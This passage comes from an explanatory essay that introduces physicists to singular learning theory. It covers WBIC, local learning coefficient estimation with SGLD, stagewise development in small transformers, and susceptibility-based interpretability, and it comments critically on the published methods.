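In the comments under the post, a defender disputes that singular learning theory is a theory of infinite data. The theory does use the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, but so does most of statistics, and the hard part of the mathematics concerns the difference between that average and the loss on an actual sample. The expansion in $\log n$ raises a separate question, whether the neglected terms are small. Physicists routinely use such expansions without proving this, and the defender thinks only experiments can show where one works.

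A critic in the same thread replies that one can also work out cases on paper. The critic asks whether the terms the theory treats as leading are the larger ones at the sample size where a network starts to generalise, and guesses that in very wide networks they are not. The critic adds that the weights computing a given function usually do not form a small region around one point.

The binary perceptron supports the critic, since it learns the rule perfectly while the leading term is zero. The toy model of superposition supports the defender. It has 33 samples per parameter at the transition, and the formula, with help from the prior term, predicted the right jump at roughly the right place. Neither is close to the conditions in a large language model. Daniel Murfet told Filan in 2024 that whether phase transitions matter in very large models was an open empirical question, although his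 group had seen four or five distinct stages in the training of language models with about three million parameters.

The positions are closer than the titles of the posts suggest. Vaintrob expects singularities to matter in a few collective variables, once a theory like mean field has accounted for the bulk of the weights, and he calls for a theory that combines mean field with the study of singularities. The addition network is a plausible place to start, since Rubin and colleagues reduce each frequency to an energy that is a polynomial in two order parameters, and the methods used here for small loss functions would apply to it. According to *Mean field sequence*, another LessWrong post, this kind of analysis would have produced the algorithm for modular addition "for free", without anyone first reverse-engineering a trained network. That may be true for addition, whose symmetries separate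 the frequencies, but few tasks are so symmetric, and even for addition the calculation needed a specially chosen weight decay.

### Which habits carry over

Someone who has studied the statistical physics of perceptrons already knows the Gibbs distribution over weights, the trade-off between energy and entropy, and the difference between stable and metastable phases. Perhaps their most valuable habit is asking which quantity went to infinity first, because it prompts them to ask how many samples the researchers used to estimate a learning coefficient and whether the estimate changes with $n$.

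Other habits from statistical physics also cause problems in singular learning theory. Dividing the free energy by $d$ and dropping the terms that vanish discards $\lambda\log n$, the term the theory is about, whenever $\lambda$ is small compared with $d$. Self-averaging can fail at fixed $d$, where the same jump can occur at quite different sample sizes for two data sets. The ratio $n/d$ loses its special role because adding weights can leave $\lambda$ unchanged. Overlaps average over details that developmental interpretability studies, such as which solution a particular network has reached.

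This background prepares a physicist well to read the formula, provided they do not mistake $\lambda$ for a density per parameter. It gives $\lambda$ for the continuous perceptron, and an outline of the free energy at finite $n$ that resolution of singularities does not provide, but no general method for singular models. It also does not prove Watanabe's theorem, because even a rigorous replica formula usually determines the free energy only to leading order in $d$, whereas the theorem controls it up to a bounded remainder at fixed $d$. The training is more directly useful for measuring $\lambda$. The noisy gradient descent that Rubin and colleagues ran to equilibrium is closely related to the samplers that estimate $\lambda$, and a physicist knows how easily such a simulation can look equilibrated when it is not.

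## Measuring learning coefficients and susceptibilities in trained networks

Researchers in developmental interpretability spend much of their time running samplers on networks whose true loss nobody can write down. They want to estimate $\lambda$, or something close to it, at the weights training has reached. They do this by measuring a mean energy at a suitable temperature, which a physicist can do without learning new mathematics.

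### The free energy from a single temperature

Let $F(\beta) = -\log\int e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$. At $\beta=0$ this is zero, because the prior integrates to one, and at $\beta=1$ it is the free energy $F_n$. Its derivatives are

$$F'(\beta) = \langle nL_n\rangle_\beta, \qquad F''(\beta) = -\mathrm{Var}_\beta(nL_n),$$

where the brackets denote an average over the tempered posterior. Integrating the first one gives

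$$F_n = \int_0^1\langle nL_n\rangle_\beta\,d\beta .$$

This is thermodynamic integration. In practice one samples at several temperatures and adds up the mean energies. In 2012 Watanabe found a shortcut that needs only one temperature. By the mean value theorem, the mean energy equals $F_n$ at some $\beta^*$ between 0 and 1. Because $F''$ is negative, the mean energy falls as $\beta$ rises, so there is only one such $\beta^*$.

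Equipartition gives the value of $\beta^*$. Well above $\beta = 1/n$, the mean energy is $nL_n(w_0)+\lambda/\beta$ to leading order. Below $1/n$ the data hardly constrain the weights, and that range adds only a bounded amount to the integral. So

$$F_n - nL_n(w_0) \approx \int_{1/n}^1\frac\lambda\beta\,d\beta = \lambda\log n .$$

The $\lambda\log n$ term in the free-energy formula is thus the integral of the thermal energy $\lambda/\beta$ over $\beta$ from $1/n$ to 1. The mean energy matches the free energy when $\lambda/\beta^* = \lambda\log n$. Here $\lambda$ cancels, so $\beta^* = 1/\log n$ and one can choose the temperature without knowing $\lambda$. Watanabe named the mean energy at this temperature the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC).

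The approximation drops terms of order 1, and these can be large. For a Gaussian mean with a prior interval of width 10 and 100 observations, the free energy is 3.7 nats above the loss of the best fit. WBIC gives $\tfrac12\log100 = 2.3$ nats, because it ignores the prior's width. The exact $\beta^*$ is 0.14, compared with $1/\log 100 = 0.22$. WBIC therefore overestimates the marginal likelihood here, the same direction of bias as in the title of *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019). In *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, Friel, McKeone and colleagues (2015) studied a model they could solve exactly, and found that the single-temperature method with the correct $\beta^*$ had a smaller mean squared error than a well-tuned thermodynamic integration. They add that finding the correct $\beta^*$ is generally intractable,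 so people use $1/\log n$.

Measuring $\lambda$ is less demanding, since constants cancel in a difference. Watanabe considers two inverse temperatures $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, both proportional to $1/\log n$, and proves that the difference between their mean energies, divided by $1/\beta_1-1/\beta_2$, converges to $\lambda$. This doesn't require knowing $w_0$.

The convergence can be very slow. The leading error in WBIC is random with mean zero, and its standard deviation is below $\sqrt{\lambda\log n/2}$ if the model contains the truth. In a regular model this error vanishes, because the noise lowers the loss on one side of the minimum and raises it on the other, and the two effects cancel. In the model $y=w^2x$ with zero true slope, $w$ and $-w$ give the same prediction, so the noise changes the loss in the same direction on both sides and does not cancel. The true $\lambda$ is 0.25, and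 by Watanabe's formula its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.08 at 10,000 samples. This standard deviation falls as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so halving it would take $10^{16}$ samples.

### A particle on a spring

No sampler can explore the whole posterior of a large network, and people who study training want to know about one particular set of weights $w^*$ anyway. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the free energy to a neighbourhood of $w^*$. Rearranging the mean energy $nL_n(w^*)+\lambda/\beta$ gives their estimator:

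$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\bigr], \qquad \beta = \frac1{\log n}.$$

It is the mean excess energy in units of the temperature. The average runs over a distribution proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\Bigr\},$$

in which the last term acts as a spring of stiffness $\gamma$ that ties the sampler to $w^*$.

The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Langevin dynamics describes a particle in a viscous fluid, which drifts downhill while thermal kicks push it about at random. With small steps it visits each state about as often as the Gibbs distribution prescribes. Each step changes the weights by

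$$\Delta w = -\frac\epsilon2\bigl[n\beta\nabla L_m(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\bigr]+\sqrt\epsilon\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch of $m$ examples. Using batches makes a step about as cheap as a step of ordinary training, but it removes the guarantee that the samples follow the intended distribution.

A physicist can predict how the spring affects the answer. (This calculation and the ones below that use particular settings are fresh, not taken from a published source.) For a quadratic loss with curvature $h_a$ in direction $a$, equipartition gives

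$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_a\frac{n\beta h_a}{n\beta h_a+\gamma}.$$

This is half of MacKay's effective number of parameters, with the spring in place of weight decay. A direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$. For a small language model discussed below, researchers used $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=300$, so a direction with curvature 10 counts half as much as a regular one, and a direction with curvature 1 counts about a tenth as much.

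Quartic directions add almost nothing to the estimate at these settings. For a loss of $\tfrac12w^4$ the learning coefficient is $1/4$, but the spring holds $w$ within about 0.06 of zero, where the loss is tiny, so the estimate is about 0.0005. It would come near $1/4$ only if the coefficient of $w^4$ were in the thousands. This supports Vaintrob's complaint about names, because at such settings the estimate is a good measure of how quickly the loss rises around $w^*$ but doesn't show that any singularity is responsible.

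Weakening the spring slows sampling along flat directions. With a step size $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and $\gamma=300$, the sampler's position along a flat direction decorrelates in about six steps, so chains of 200 steps are long enough. Without the spring, a direction with curvature 0.01 would take about 6,700 steps. If the curvature exceeds about 120, each step overshoots and tends to land farther from the minimum than it started, so the chain diverges.

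Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* by comparing SGLD with a slower sampler that uses all the data at every step. (They print the estimator with $1/\beta$ where $\beta$ belongs, evidently by mistake.) Their test network had ten inputs, two hidden layers of twenty ReLU units and ten outputs. On data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, the two samplers agreed almost exactly, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones.

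They then generated deep linear networks of random depths and widths, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that the estimates matched Aoyagi's exact values. They note that her formula gives the smallest coefficient over all the best weights, whereas they measured the coefficient at one random choice of those weights. The two agree for weight matrices of full rank, because such weights lie on a smooth part of the flat set, where counting directions is enough to find the coefficient. Testing the estimator near a crossing requires networks of deliberately lower rank.

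The logarithmic correction at a crossing shrinks slowly as $n\beta$ grows, so it matters more when $n\beta$ is small. For the loss $x^2y^2$ on the square, with $n\beta=30$ and no spring, even perfect sampling would give an estimate of 0.31, while the true learning coefficient is 0.5.

Differences between networks are more reliable than single values, since many of these errors affect all the networks alike. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated learning coefficient and raised the accuracy on test images. The training loss could not have revealed this difference, because it fell to about zero in most runs.

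### Stages in two small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the estimated learning coefficient while training two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The first was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The second had about 50,000 parameters. It received a list of input-output pairs from a random linear function and had to predict the output for a new input, which required learning the function from the list.

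For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each saved checkpoint, which took about 200 hours on one GPU. For the regression model, they ran ten chains of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each. They smoothed the resulting curve, marked the points where it levelled off and called the intervals between them stages. They then looked for what had changed inside the network during each stage.

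| Stage | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | uses word position, learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token start to form |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | "induction heads" form, which continue a sequence seen earlier in the text |
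| Language 5 | after 17,000 | nothing significant found |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | learns the function from the examples |
| Regression 3 and 4 | 40,000–320,000 | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
| Regression 5 | after 320,000 | nothing significant found |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

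The estimate rose during the second regression stage, when the model learned its task. It fell during the third language stage and during the third and fourth regression stages. In the regression model, part of the fall probably comes from weights that went to zero, since the output no longer depends on them. Hoogland and colleagues cannot fully explain the fall in the third language stage. They motivate their method with transitions in Watanabe's theory in which $\lambda$ rises, and they describe the falls as an open problem. Networks that grok show a similar decline.

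Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds. The first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared every time. In the regression model, the usual curvature measures, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, missed three of the four boundaries between stages. However, two of the four are plainly visible in the loss.

The match between stages and structure is suggestive, but it isn't strong evidence for the claim in the paper's title that geometry drives development. Hoogland and colleagues chose their measures of structure from what others had already discovered about such models, and searched for changes that coincided with the stages. The stage boundaries depend on how much one smooths the curve, how far apart the checkpoints are, and how flat the curve must be to count as level. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this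 and leave a test of cause and effect to future work.

The absolute values of the estimates are harder to interpret. Hoogland and colleagues set $n\beta = m/\log m$, where $m$ is the batch size, because the standard choice would need ever smaller steps as the data set grows. For the language model, $m=100$ and $n\beta$ is about 22, so an estimate of 20 would mean that the sampled networks have, on average, 0.9 nats more loss per token than the trained one. That is a large perturbation, far from the limit in which the free-energy formula holds.

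The theory also requires the weights to be at a minimum, which they aren't during training. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the estimator still works, but the spring explains why it is stable. If the loss has a gradient $g$ at $w^*$, the sampler moves downhill until the spring stops it, which lowers the estimate by about $(n\beta\|g\|)^2/\gamma$. With $n\beta=22$ and $\gamma=100$, a gradient of norm 1 lowers it by about 5, and a gradient of norm 0.1 by about 0.05. A strong spring therefore keeps the estimate stable, but the estimate is no longer strictly the learning coefficient of any minimum.

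### Susceptibilities

Physicists can study how a magnet is built by applying a weak field and measuring how the magnetisation responds. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to a language model, using a small change in the data in place of the field.

Mix a little of another data distribution $q'$ into the original, $q_h = (1-h)q+hq'$. The averaged loss becomes $L+h\,\Delta L$, where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Let $A(w)$ be any quantity that depends on the weights. Its posterior average is

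$$\langle A\rangle_h = \frac{\int A\,e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\varphi\,dw}{\int e^{-n\beta(L+h\Delta L)}\varphi\,dw}.$$

Differentiate at $h=0$. The numerator contributes $-n\beta\langle A\,\Delta L\rangle$ and the denominator contributes $+n\beta\langle A\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Dividing by $n\beta$ gives the susceptibility:

$$\chi = \frac1{n\beta}\frac{\partial\langle A\rangle_h}{\partial h}\Big|_{h=0} = -\mathrm{Cov}(A,\Delta L).$$

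One can therefore predict the response to new data from fluctuations under the old data, without retraining. In physics this is called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. For example, a magnet's response to a field is proportional to the variance of its magnetisation.

Baker and colleagues choose $A$ to be the excess loss when only one component of the network, such as an attention head, varies and the other weights stay fixed. Its average is proportional to an estimate of $\lambda$ for that component, so the susceptibility indicates how fast this estimate changes with the data. In a quadratic well, this $A$ responds to a change in the curvature but not to a shift of the minimum. The susceptibility is negative if the new data make the loss steeper in the component's directions.

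The new data can be as little as one token in one context. A negative value, relative to the average over tokens, means that disturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss also makes this token less likely. Baker and colleagues say that the head "expresses" the token when the value is negative and "suppresses" it when the value is positive.

They tested this on a two-layer model of the kind that Hoogland and colleagues studied. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, including code, patents, legal opinions and e-mails. They computed the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads to each token, then analysed each layer's susceptibilities with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation.

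The first pattern explains 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second, and it is nearly the same for every head. It separates the ends of words from their beginnings, and Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation. The second pattern explains only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it is more impressive. It separates the five heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work had identified, from the other eleven. If each head were assigned a side by coin toss, the chance of this separation in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. The same separation appeared in four independently trained models. The third pattern relates to closing brackets, though less clearly.

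The first pattern may have a duller explanation. Because only the head's own weights vary in $A$, the published estimator uses two different averages. It averages $A$ and its product with $\Delta L$ over the head's weights alone, and it averages $\Delta L$ by itself over all the weights. Rearranging it gives

$$\hat\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{head}}(A,\Delta L) + \langle A\rangle_{\text{head}}\bigl(\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}-\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{head}}\bigr).$$

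The term with $\langle\Delta L\rangle_{\text{all}}$ is a per-token number times a positive per-head number, so it gives every head the same pattern across tokens, up to scale. It is large for tokens that the model predicts much worse when all its weights are perturbed. Word endings and repeated sequences are plausible examples, and both score positive in the first pattern. Rerunning the analysis with the same average in both places would show how much of that pattern remains.

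The method requires a lot of computation. The token-level analysis took 16 processors 50 hours each. Baker and colleagues also applied the method to all 384 heads of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, which cost about \$5,000 for one checkpoint. They consider sampling quality the main limitation, since no one understands well how the settings of SGLD affect susceptibilities. They also doubt that principal components alone will reveal much in larger models.

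In later work, *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) replaced principal components with a clustering method. It found 510 interpretable groups of tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model of about 14 million parameters, ranging from grammatical patterns to mathematical notation. Half of the groups matched features found by sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a model's activations into many rarely active parts. Two quite different methods therefore recover much of the same structure.

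*Patterning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding a change in the data that moves a set of measured averages in a desired way. One can solve for this change if one knows how far each small change in the data moves those averages. This would be useful for AI safety, because developers could shape what a model learns instead of inspecting it afterwards. But linear response is reliable only for small changes, and it predicts where the posterior moves. A network trained by gradient descent may not follow the posterior, just as one failed to move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

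### What still depends on the geometry

These derivations don't require algebraic geometry. A physicist could have invented the estimator as a measurement of heat capacity and read its output as an effective number of degrees of freedom at the chosen temperature. Calling that output a learning coefficient requires Watanabe's theorem, which implies that with more data and a weaker spring the output would converge to a fixed rational number. That number doesn't depend on the network's parameterisation, and it also governs the test error of a Bayesian learner.

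The sampler does not detect when the theorem's conditions fail. The earlier example of a Gaussian whose mean must lie on a parabola has a learning coefficient of $1/4$ but violates the variance condition. At 10,000 samples and $\beta=1/\log n$, the estimate measured from the true best parameter averages about $-1.4$, although a learning coefficient cannot be negative. In practice, one measures from the best fit to the sample, and the estimate then averages about 0.5, which is plausible but twice the correct value. No one knows the true distribution for a language model, so no one can check the condition directly.

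The exact values for test networks also come from algebraic geometry. Without Aoyagi's formula, Furman and Lau could have checked the estimator only against other samplers or on networks simple enough to solve by counting flat directions, so they couldn't have tested whether it handles crossings.

Of the four jobs, measurement suffers least when a physicist skips the algebra. Understanding the formula requires only equipartition and the free energy. Calculating $\lambda$ by hand is rarely necessary, because sampling replaces the calculation wherever no formula exists. A physicist who relies on the proof without working through it should still know its conditions as well as its conclusion.

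### What newcomers can expect

Published advice to newcomers supports this. MATS, for example, prefers people who can run experiments. The most concrete guidance, in the appendix to the paper by Hoogland and colleagues, is all about sampling. They recommend a step size large enough for each chain to converge but small enough to stay stable, the weakest spring that keeps the chain from escaping to a better minimum, and a $\beta$ as large as possible but no larger than $1/\log n$. They also recommend plotting the running estimate for every chain to find those that diverge, haven't converged or have escaped, which are familiar problems to physicists who have run Monte Carlo simulations.

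Papers in the field also draw on statistical physics directly. Baker and colleagues cite Balasubramanian, and LaMont and Wiggins, for treating a network as a thermodynamic system, and they take their definition of internal structure from a condensed matter textbook.

No one seems to have systematically studied how physicists have fared after moving into the field, and first-hand accounts are hard to find. The nearest thing to one is Schulz's blog post on the free-energy formula, which is more about learning the formula than doing the research.
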